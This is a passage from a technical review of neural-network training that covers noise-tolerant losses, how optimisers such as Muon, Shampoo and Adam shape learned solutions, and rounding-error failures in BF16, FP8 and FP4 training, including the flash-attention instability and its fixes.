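Cross-entropy is sensitive to mislabelled examples because it keeps falling as a network grows more confident in the given label, so the network can lower its loss by memorising mistakes. Label smoothing limits this by giving the labelled class a target of 1 − a + a/K and every other class a/K, where K is the number of classes and a is the smoothing strength. For ten classes and a = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91 ≈ 4.5, and a larger lead raises it.

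Noise-tolerant losses reduce the influence of examples that the model finds very unlikely. One of them, generalised cross-entropy, is

loss = (1 − p^k) / k

where p is the probability of the given label and k lies between 0 and 1. As k approaches 0 the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at k = 1 it is simply 1 − p. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy pulls on that label's logit with a strength of 0.99, and generalised cross-entropy with k = 0.7 pulls with a strength of 0.04. If the label is wrong, this is what the developer wants.

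If the label is right but the example is unusual, such as a waterbird on land, the network may never learn it because its influence on training is reduced. Group DRO instead gives more weight to whatever has a high loss, including mislabelled examples. Neither loss distinguishes rare examples from mislabelled ones, and the standard benchmarks contain both. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

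### Ranking the losses

Adversarial training has the best track record, but only for resisting adversarial attacks. Many teams have used it to improve accuracy under a common attack, both on small photos and on ImageNet. It nearly always lowers accuracy on clean images, and it has not been shown to help with ordinary distribution shifts.

Last-layer retraining and Group DRO come next. Several teams have found large gains from both when the groups are known and well represented. Last-layer retraining is the better first choice because it takes much less compute and needs fewer labels. Group DRO does less well when methods are tuned equally, since resampling then almost matches it. The evidence for both comes mainly from models the size of ResNet-50 and BERT, and labelling the groups in trillions of tokens of web text would be impractical.

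Label smoothing ranks first for use in published training runs. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used it with a strength of 0.1 and reported better translations but worse next-token probabilities. This is evidence that label smoothing improves average quality, but not that it improves robustness. Noise-tolerant losses rank lower because large published runs have seldom used them and they can worsen performance on rare groups.

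IRM comes last. It has a clear rationale, but it did not beat ordinary training when both received the same tuning.

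## What the optimiser changes besides training speed

Many different weight settings give nearly the same loss, and the optimiser partly determines which one a training run reaches. Researchers usually compare optimisers by speed, but some now argue that the choice of optimiser also affects what a model forgets and which cues it relies on.

### Four update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule. For a weight w with gradient g and learning rate η, it is

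w_new = w − η·g

Adam is AdamW without the weight decay, with m and v again the running averages of the gradient and its square:

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, and η is 0.1. SGD changes the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.001. With Adam, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so both weights change by about 0.1. The small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, shortens the second step by about one part in a million.

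Shampoo and Muon update a whole matrix of weights, W, at once. If G is the matrix of gradients, Shampoo's rule is

W_new = W − η·L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4)

Here L is a running sum of G·Gᵀ and R is a running sum of Gᵀ·G. They record how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together, which Adam ignores. Muon's rule is

W_new = W − η·U·Vᵀ

U and V come from the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix, G = U·S·Vᵀ, which writes G as a sum of simple patterns. S lists the strength of each pattern, called its singular value. Muon leaves S out, which sets every strength to 1. In practice, it decomposes a running average of the gradients instead of G.

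### How Muon equalises an update

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient matrix has the rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). This matrix is the sum of two patterns. One moves all four weights in the same direction and has a strength of 2. The other moves the two diagonal weights one way and the remaining two the opposite way, with a strength of 0.02. The optimisers treat the patterns very differently:

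| Optimiser | Rows of the update, before the learning rate | Strengths of the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1.01, 0.99), (0.99, 1.01) | 2 and 0.02 |
| Adam, without running averages | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Adam makes the four individual steps equal, which erases the weak pattern, while Muon makes the two patterns equally strong. Shampoo's first step is the same as Muon's, because L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) each divide a pattern's strength by the square root of its original value, and together they make the strengths equal. Later steps differ because Shampoo adds up information from earlier gradients.

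An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation. It divides the matrix by its overall size, then applies a formula five times that changes each singular value s to

3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

In the example, the singular values start at 1.00 and 0.01. They are 0.72 and 0.40 after three rounds, and both are about 0.70 after five. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, found that using three rounds instead of five cut the training time of a small language model by 22% but raised its average loss over the run by 0.7%.

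Muon normally updates only the matrices inside the network. AdamW still updates the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer. A later section on loss spikes discusses the output layer's drift under Adam.

### The case that optimisers select different solutions

A neural network's loss has many low points, so optimisers that take different paths can end at different solutions. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that these solutions can differ in kind even when they fit the data equally well. They want researchers to design optimisers that favour solutions with useful properties, even if training becomes slower.

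Their main example is forgetting, which happens when a network learns a new task and gets worse at an old one. In one experiment, a small network learned three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The team tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and gave all three the same starting weights in each of ten runs. At the end, Shampoo had the best average result across the three versions. Because training on each version stopped when its test error was lowest, the team attributes Shampoo's lead to less forgetting.

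In another experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, making one pass through each pair. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD and Adam disturb more of the network than necessary. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights and should rise by 1. Raising either weight by 1 would be enough, but an optimiser that treats them independently may raise both and overshoot. Shampoo partly accounts for such interactions. Consistent with this, the network trained with Shampoo represented the scrambled digits in fewer dimensions, which may leave more room for later tasks.

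The second test case is sparsity, where most weights are so close to zero that developers can remove them with little harm. An earlier method, Power-propagation, replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1) and trains φ instead. With α = 2, gradient descent on φ changes θ by about −4η·|θ|·g. With equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimiser could get the same effect without changing the network, by multiplying each gradient by a power of |θ|. Power-propagation works much less well with ordinary Adam, which evens out large and small gradients.

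They describe both cases as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. They ran the forgetting experiments on tiny networks, and for the sparsity argument they reinterpreted an existing method without running a new experiment. They also concede that rewriting the model could achieve whatever a new optimiser does, but reply that a developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture and can choose the optimiser.

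### Rare facts

Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns could help a model learn facts that seldom appear in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, first looked for the layers in which Muon makes a difference. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest:

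| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss on new text after 10,000 steps | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Attention: query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Attention: value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of the above | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices, which select the earlier words the model draws on, account for little of the gain. The value and output matrices determine what information the model takes from those words, and the feed-forward layers process it further. Earlier research found that models store facts mainly in the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

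Wang and colleagues treat such a matrix as a sum of patterns, one for each fact. One pattern might link "The United Nations headquarters is located in" to "New York City". Frequent facts produce stronger patterns in the gradient than rare ones, but Muon learns both at the same rate. The team proved this for a simplified one-layer model. When the best-learned fact has a probability close to 1 after a Muon update, so does the worst-learned fact. With plain gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact falls towards zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can give either result, depending on how the model represents the facts.

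Models were then trained with SGD, Adam or Muon to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. All three optimisers did well on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Muon learned faster than Adam, and SGD did poorly. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices again gave most of the benefit.

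The size of the gain on web text is doubtful. Replacing Adam with Muon lowered the loss by 0.36, but *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports a drop of 0.06 for a model with 124 million weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports differences of 0.03 to 0.20 in separately tuned runs of small models. The experiments differ in data and length, but a poorly tuned Adam would explain the drop of 0.36 and might also exaggerate Muon's lead on rare facts.

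Akhtar and colleagues ran an independent check with images, training a small vision transformer on 100 classes of photos, with 450 examples of the most common class and 4 of the rarest. Muon's overall accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than AdamW's, but its accuracy on the rare classes was only 2.1 points higher. Rare classes therefore gained less than common ones, which is not what one would expect from equal learning.

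### When learning everything at once backfires

A weak pattern in the gradient can be a rare fact or a spurious cue. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon loses a useful bias towards simple solutions. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and takes a time proportional to √s for each. If two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

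One experiment compared SGD and Muon on MNIST images with a spurious cue, an added pixel whose position gave away the digit. The networks were trained on images with the pixel and tested on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the shape of the digit first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be a stronger pattern than the shape.

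This partly reconciles their results with *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which found that Adam is less prone than SGD to learn simple solutions and generalises better on several datasets with spurious correlations. A preference for simple patterns does harm when the spurious cue is the simplest pattern in the data, but helps when the useful feature is the stronger one.

Another experiment used seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, it also solved the other 35, because it had learned one internal representation that all the formats shared. With simplified Muon, it solved the 14 training combinations perfectly but failed on unseen ones.

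SGD's solution to this task used about four dimensions, as many as the task required, while simplified Muon's used many more. In Pascanu and colleagues' forgetting experiment, Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, used fewer dimensions than SGD. The tasks differ too much for these results to contradict each other, but the results don't support a general rule that matrix-based optimisers produce either compact or spread-out solutions.

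### Equal errors, different predictions

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 are both off by 1 but differ from each other by 2.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreement in forecasts of how much S&P 500 stock prices would swing from day to day. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon, running each combination 13 times. In 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations, they could not detect a difference in average error, though this does not show that the errors were equal. Only 31 comparisons passed a stricter test, which required the errors, around 0.58, to be within 0.005 of each other.

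To separate the effect of the optimiser from chance, the team retrained each network with all three optimisers, using the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser altered the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimiser. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on the transformer. Each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so these are comparisons of complete set-ups, not update rules alone.

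The differences affected decisions based on the forecasts. Cortesi and colleagues used the models to rank stocks by expected volatility and built portfolios from the rankings. Two versions of the simplest network gave nearly the same return for the risk taken, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411. But one replaced 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%, so the first would have had much higher trading costs. These figures were calculated partly on data the models had trained on, and no optimiser always led to the least trading.

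This is another example of underspecification, but here the optimiser varies instead of the random seed. Underspecification is easier to find in financial data because they are so noisy that many different functions fit about equally well. A standard linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks. The result shows that the optimiser can have an effect that test error doesn't reveal, but not how large that effect is in language models.

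### Flat and sharp minima

One explanation of why optimisers lead to different results is the flat-minimum hypothesis, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997. It holds that solutions generalise better if the loss rises slowly around them. Near a minimum, the loss at a distance d is approximately

L = L_min + ½·h·d²

where h is the curvature, or sharpness. Suppose new data move the minimum by 0.1. A model at the old minimum then loses 0.005 if h is 1 and 0.5 if h is 100.

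An optimiser's settings limit how sharp a minimum it can settle in. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η·h, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves away from any minimum with a curvature above 20. Cortesi and colleagues saw a related effect in their simplest network trained with SGD. When they cut the learning rate tenfold, the curvature rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling, so the larger steps had helped keep the network in a flatter region. The effect was less clear with Adam and Muon.

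*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. On four small networks trained on MNIST, the quasi-Newton method found minima with much lower training loss, but these generalised less well. With early stopping, the two methods did about equally well on new images, though the quasi-Newton solutions still had higher loss barriers between them than the SGD solutions did. SGD used batches of 64 images and the quasi-Newton method used the whole training set at every step, so some of the difference may come from SGD's noisier gradients.

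Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for flat minima directly. It resembles adversarial training, except that it changes the weights instead of the input:

minimise over w: max over changes e with |e| ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move temporarily uphill, to w + ρ·g/|g|.
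3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to w and use the second gradient for the update.

With ρ = 0.1, SAM's objective adds 0.005 to the loss at a minimum with curvature h = 1 and 0.5 at a minimum with h = 100. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. According to Pascanu and colleagues, SAM has worked better than adding a sharpness penalty to the loss.

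In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Suppose a network outputs a·b·x, where a and b are weights in successive layers, and the right output is x. Any pair with a·b = 1 gives the right output for every input. For an input of 1 and the loss ½(a·b − 1)², the greatest curvature at such a pair is a² + b². This is 2 for a = b = 1 and about 100 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function. Ordinary networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, allow the same rescaling.

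Sharpness measured in this way therefore cannot by itself explain why one network generalises better than another. SAM has a similar problem, because the distance ρ also depends on the scale of the weights. Flatness may still matter once researchers fix the scale or use a measure that rescaling does not affect. The objection also does not count against SAM's practical results, which have to be judged by experimental comparisons.

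### Speed-ups under equal tuning

The evidence that some new optimisers train faster than AdamW is much stronger than the evidence that they produce more robust models. The speed advantage that Wen and colleagues measured had shrunk to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, with about 20 training tokens per weight. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. With eight times as many tokens per weight, SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, overtook Muon on some models.

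Later work on larger models does not support the prediction. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights and trillions of training tokens. Their advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to Wen and colleagues' work, again found that ordinary Muon needed about 10% less data than AdamW's trend implied at 1.2 billion weights. A variant called MuonH, which controls the size of the weight matrices instead of using weight decay, gained 20–30%. At 8 billion weights, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

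Equal tuning can also shrink a claimed gain without removing it. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a new weight-decay schedule for Muon and found that about 90% of its benefit disappeared in small models once the ordinary schedule was tuned as carefully. The share that remained rose from 10% to 21% as the models became eight times larger. Advantages therefore do not always shrink with scale, and a small trial can understate them as well as overstate them.

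Speed-ups measured in tokens leave out the time and memory that each step takes. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, which proposes a cheaper rival to SOAP, gives these figures for models with 760 million weights:

| Optimiser | Loss | Optimiser memory, relative to AdamW | Time per step, relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
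| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The extra time some optimisers take can cancel their gain. Muon beat AdamW in all 20 of Akhtar and colleagues' paired runs when both used the same amount of data. With equal training time on one graphics chip, AdamW had a 3–7% lower average loss on the two language models, while Muon still led by about 20% on images. These results are weak evidence about large runs, because the models had at most 34 million weights and the Muon code was a basic version. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that Muon took 1.45 times as long as AdamW per pass through the data, and SOAP 1.72 times, but both reached a lower loss than AdamW in the same total time. Li, Pan and colleagues' *OmniOpt* (2026) compared optimisers on models with up to 1 billion weights. It found that no optimiser was best on every measure, and that the rankings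 changed with model size, text length and type of data.

Muon may also be more sensitive than AdamW to the choice of settings. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimiser. Picking one at random would give an average loss 13.7% above the best available for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With the best of ten random picks, the expected gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%, so the difference matters most to teams that can run only a few trials.

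### Testing robustness directly

Most optimiser benchmarks would not detect the effects that Pascanu and colleagues describe. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and test loss followed the same trend for every optimiser, and that their longest-trained models with 1.2 billion weights averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon. The optimisers look interchangeable on these measures, as did those in the finance study until Cortesi and colleagues compared individual predictions.

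*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) tests robustness more directly and reports that models trained with Muon handle noisy images, blurred images and text with typing errors better than models trained with Adam. They also did slightly better when adapted to new tasks. A vision transformer scored 86.0% on a set of flower photos after training with Muon and 84.6% with Adam, while on food photos the difference was 0.3 points. These tests use artificial corruptions and ordinary transfer tasks, so the results do not conflict with Dragutinović and colleagues' finding that Muon can rely more on a spurious cue.

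Any benefit may also depend on later training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* found that whether Muon or AdamW gives the better model after fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data. A lower pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee a better fine-tuned model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two optimisers for the fine-tuning itself and found that the choice had no large effect on the quality of the answers, although the comparison used only one model per optimiser.

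Kimi K2's developers combined Muon with attention clipping, which the next section covers, and Dragutinović and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 as another model trained with Muon. Without matching AdamW runs, we can't tell from these models whether Muon increases or reduces brittleness. A better test would train models to the same loss with each optimiser, using several seeds, and compare how much their answers change when a harmless detail of the prompt changes.

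## Rounding error in low-precision training

The hardware has to round each update an optimiser calculates before storing it. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and multiply faster, so developers train large models with as few bits as they can. Most rounding errors are harmless, but errors that push the weights in the same direction thousands of times can make a training run fail even if it seemed stable.

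### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand. The exponent sets the power of two and the significand holds the digits, so 5 is +1.25 × 2². The significand normally starts with 1, and the format stores only the fraction after it. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps. The FP8 and FP4 versions are named by how many of each they have, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

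| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers, so 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds to the nearest number and breaks ties in favour of the one whose last bit is 0, which here is 256. A program that starts at 256 and adds 1 a thousand times in BF16 therefore still has 256 at the end.

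### The standard safeguards

If a weight stored in BF16 is 1 and each update adds 0.001, every result rounds back to 1 and the weight never changes. Mixed-precision training prevents this by adding the updates to an FP32 master copy of the weights, then making a 16-bit copy for the multiplications. After four updates the master weight is 1.004, which rounds to 1.0078 in the BF16 copy.

Loss scaling keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Without it, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ would become zero. If the software multiplies the loss by 1,024, that gradient becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before the update. BF16 has the same range as FP32 and rarely needs loss scaling.

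FP8 and FP4 have too little range for one scale factor to suit a whole model, so each small block of numbers gets its own. In the microscaling (MX) formats, 32 numbers share a factor that is a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 and finer factors. If the largest number in a block is 0.0006, E4M3 would round it to zero without scaling. Dividing it by a scale factor of 2⁻¹⁹ gives about 315, which E4M3 stores as 320, and multiplying back gives 0.00061.

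Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small changes are not always lost. In BF16, 257 becomes 256 or 258 with equal probability, and 256.5 becomes 258 a quarter of the time. A program that adds 1 to 256 a hundred times ends at 356 on average, though any single run may be off by several units.

### Tracing the flash-attention failure

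Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The score for two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, multiplied by a constant α. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities P, and the output O = PV is the average of the values V, weighted by P. Flash attention, a widely used method, computes this in blocks without storing the full table of scores.

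For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, could fail suddenly when they trained it with flash attention in BF16. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure with a 12-layer GPT-2 that had 12 heads per layer. The loss exploded after several thousand steps. They recorded the order of the training batches and replayed it in every later run, so differences in data could not explain the results. Then they narrowed down the cause:

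1. They processed the whole text as a single block. Training still failed, so splitting the text into blocks was not the cause.
2. In the second layer, the attention weights grew abnormally. Using flash attention in that layer alone reproduced the failure, and using ordinary attention there prevented it.
3. To compute gradients, flash attention uses δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O). This multiplies each entry of a token's output by the gradient for that entry and adds up the results. An equivalent formula that uses P instead of O prevented the failure.
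4. Computing O in FP32 and everything else as before also prevented it. Doing this for only six of the heads was enough.
5. Within O, the error came from the multiplication of the values by the probabilities, before the software scales those probabilities to add up to 1.

The rounding in that multiplication was biased. Softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so the token with the largest score gets e⁰ = 1. If two tokens tie for the largest, both get exactly 1 and their values enter the sum unchanged. In one affected part of the output, nearly all the values were negative.

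The sum of two BF16 numbers between −2 and −4 is a multiple of 1/64, because both numbers are. But between −4 and −8, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/32, so about half of these sums fall exactly halfway between two storable numbers. The other terms are tiny and mostly negative, and they push the total just past the halfway point, so it rounds away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's example, −4.70399 became −4.71875. When the two numbers don't add up to a halfway point, rounding drops only the tiny terms, which causes a much smaller error in the other direction.

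### How the error accumulated

The computed output was therefore too negative. The gradient dO tended to be negative in the same places, so δ came out too large. For the weights that produce the queries, the exact gradient minus the computed one is

α · Σ (δ_BF16 − δ_FP32) · (PK)ᵀX

The sum runs over all tokens, PK is the average key weighted by the token's attention probabilities, and X is the token's input to the layer. For each token, (PK)ᵀX is a rank-one matrix, meaning it has a single pattern. Qiu and Yao found that these patterns were very similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors all acted along nearly the same low-rank direction, R.

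In the 100 steps examined before the failure, the cumulative error in δ stayed positive. The query weights grew along R, the activations grew with them, and eventually the loss exploded.

Unbiased errors would mostly have cancelled. Suppose each step adds an error of size 0.01 along R. After 10,000 steps, errors with random signs typically add up to about 1, because a random sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas errors with the same sign add up to 100. Errors that pointed in a different direction at each step would also not accumulate on the same weights.

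Qiu and Yao's fix changes the number that softmax subtracts. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the probabilities. When a row has tied largest scores, the modified version subtracts twice the largest score if that score is positive, or zero if it is negative. For scores of 3, 3 and 1, ordinary softmax computes 1, 1 and 0.135, and the modified version computes 0.050, 0.050 and 0.007. Both give probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%, but the modified version never multiplies a value by exactly 1. With this change, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with both AdamW and Muon, and a larger GPT-2 trained stably for 100,000 steps with AdamW.

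### Other attention software

In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and narrowed down its source. They used a version of flash attention based on Qiu and Yao's public code, which kept its running sums in BF16, whereas the versions supplied for graphics chips keep them in FP32. All six runs with BF16 sums collapsed within 1,400 steps, but none collapsed in 4,900 steps with FP32 sums or with the standard FlashAttention-2 software. This suggests that Qiu and Yao may have explained a fault in their own code rather than in the usual software. However, Qiu and Yao's original run failed at around step 7,000, so 4,900 steps are too few to rule out the same failure in FlashAttention-2.

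Xie and colleagues' results support the argument about cancellation. When they added the rounding error to otherwise accurate training, all five runs collapsed. When they scrambled the error's signs but kept its size, none of the four runs collapsed. An error half as large with its original signs still caused all three runs to collapse, so the consistent sign mattered more than the size.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a related failure in FlashAttention-3, a standard attention implementation. They trained a model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens. After about 25 billion tokens, the gradients began a thousandfold increase. The final loss was 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention, even though no number had overflowed. At one saved point in the run, computing the gradients of just two attention layers in FP32 removed almost all of the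 excess gradient.

Part of the error came from a shortcut in softmax that merges two operations, so the largest score no longer becomes exactly zero. Fixing this stopped the explosion, but on data saved from the failing run, the error in the query gradients was still typically about twice as large as the gradients.

The rest came from rounding the gradients of the scores to BF16. For each query, the exact gradients add up to zero, so anything that all the keys have in common cancels. Rounding breaks this cancellation. In Chen and colleagues' example, the exact gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. If all four keys have the value 65,536 in the same coordinate and α is 1/8, the query gradient in that coordinate is −24 instead of 0.

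Their correction, GProj, restores the zero sum after rounding. It cut the typical error in the query gradients to 0.34% and gave the same final loss as FP32 attention. It slowed each training step by 4.7%, compared with 33% for an optimised FP32 version. In this setting, training with Qiu and Yao's published code stalled within the first few billion tokens because its computed values became too small for the format.

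### Query-key normalisation and clipping

In Chen and colleagues' failing run, rounding errors drove up the attention scores, and the larger queries and keys then made the errors worse. Large scores also make attention learn slowly even without rounding errors, because small changes in the scores then barely change the softmax output. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, but scores of 20 and 10 give the first token more than 99.99%.

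Query-key normalisation (QK normalisation) removes the effect of vector length. *IMU-1* (2026) gives the formula

score = γ · (q / RMS(q)) · (k / RMS(k))

where q is the query, k is the key, RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries and γ is a learned multiplier. Doubling both vectors would normally quadruple their score, but here it changes nothing. The score can still grow through learned multipliers. The developers of a model for tabular data, described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), saw this happen and removed the multipliers.

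QK-Clip, which Kimi K2's developers used alongside Muon, corrects the weights without changing the formula. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a version for a self-driving model. After each update, the software finds the largest score in each head and, if it exceeds 1,000, shrinks the query and key weights by the same factor. For example, halving both sets of weights reduces a largest score of 4,000 to 1,000. Training with the clip was smoother and reached a lower loss than training without it, which had loss spikes.

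Both methods can limit the damage from rounding errors without removing them. Xie and colleagues left the fault in place and corrected only the gradients of the query and key weights. None of eight runs collapsed, whereas seven of eight collapsed when they corrected only the feed-forward layers. When they added 4-bit rounding errors outside the query and key weights, the query weights again grew until training collapsed, but QK normalisation prevented this.

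They then intervened in runs that were about to fail. Switching on QK normalisation or a clip prevented failure. Cutting the learning rate tenfold did not, and neither did Qiu and Yao's change to softmax, although Qiu and Yao had used it from the start of training. Every run that collapsed already used ordinary gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of each gradient.

Normalisation seems to limit the scores better than clipping. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), it gave lower scores and fewer large gradient spikes. That paper also adapts normalisation to multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory by storing keys in compressed form. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) had described normalisation as unsuitable for that design and proposed adjusting the learning rates of the query and key weights instead. Training was about 10% faster with this method than with normalisation,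 but the tests lasted only 5,000 steps.

### Which FP8 runs diverge

Block-wise scale factors keep numbers within range but can introduce their own bias. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models with about 20 million to 1.7 billion weights. Every BF16 run converged, but some runs that kept both weights and activations in 8-bit or 6-bit MX formats throughout training diverged and never recovered. Most of the diverging runs were larger models that had trained for longer.

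One cause was the weights of layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. These weights are often close in value. For example, a block might contain 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. The formula for MX scale factors gives 2⁻⁹ for this block, although the paper prints 2⁻⁸. Dividing the weights by 2⁻⁹ gives numbers between 452 and 463, but the largest value E4M3 can represent is 448. The software stores all five as 448, which represents 0.875, so their differences are lost.

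The team trained a small artificial network in FP32 and again in MXFP8, with the same starting weights and data. The error in the MXFP8 gradient first shrank relative to the gradient and later grew. Training tended to break down once the error was about twice the size of the gradient. In one network that diverged at around step 5,090, switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Leaving the layer-normalisation weights out of the MX format also only delayed it, so rounding those weights was not the only cause.

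Two remedies worked in the language models. One keeps activations and layer normalisation in BF16. The other uses the MX format only when computing outputs and leaves the gradient calculation in higher precision. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, the loss stayed within 0.002 of full BF16 for seven models of 160 to 540 million weights. E5M2 weights were less reliable, with a loss about 0.11 higher in three of the seven models. Training is somewhat slower with either remedy, because the fastest multiplication units need both inputs in a small format. The experiments simulated the MX formats in software, and real chips may round differently.

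All these language models used QK normalisation, so it does not prevent every rounding failure. Its learned weights sometimes had the same clustering problem.

### Training in four bits

FP4 leaves only eight possible sizes for a number before scaling, which are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared ways of training with so few values. They used a model with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion of its 32 billion weights for each token. Their combined recipe, Mosaic, adds three methods to ordinary block-wise scaling:

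- Random Hadamard transforms mix the numbers in a block so that one outlier doesn't determine the scale for all the others. Two numbers, 8 and 0, become 5.7 and 5.7, and the reverse operation restores them.
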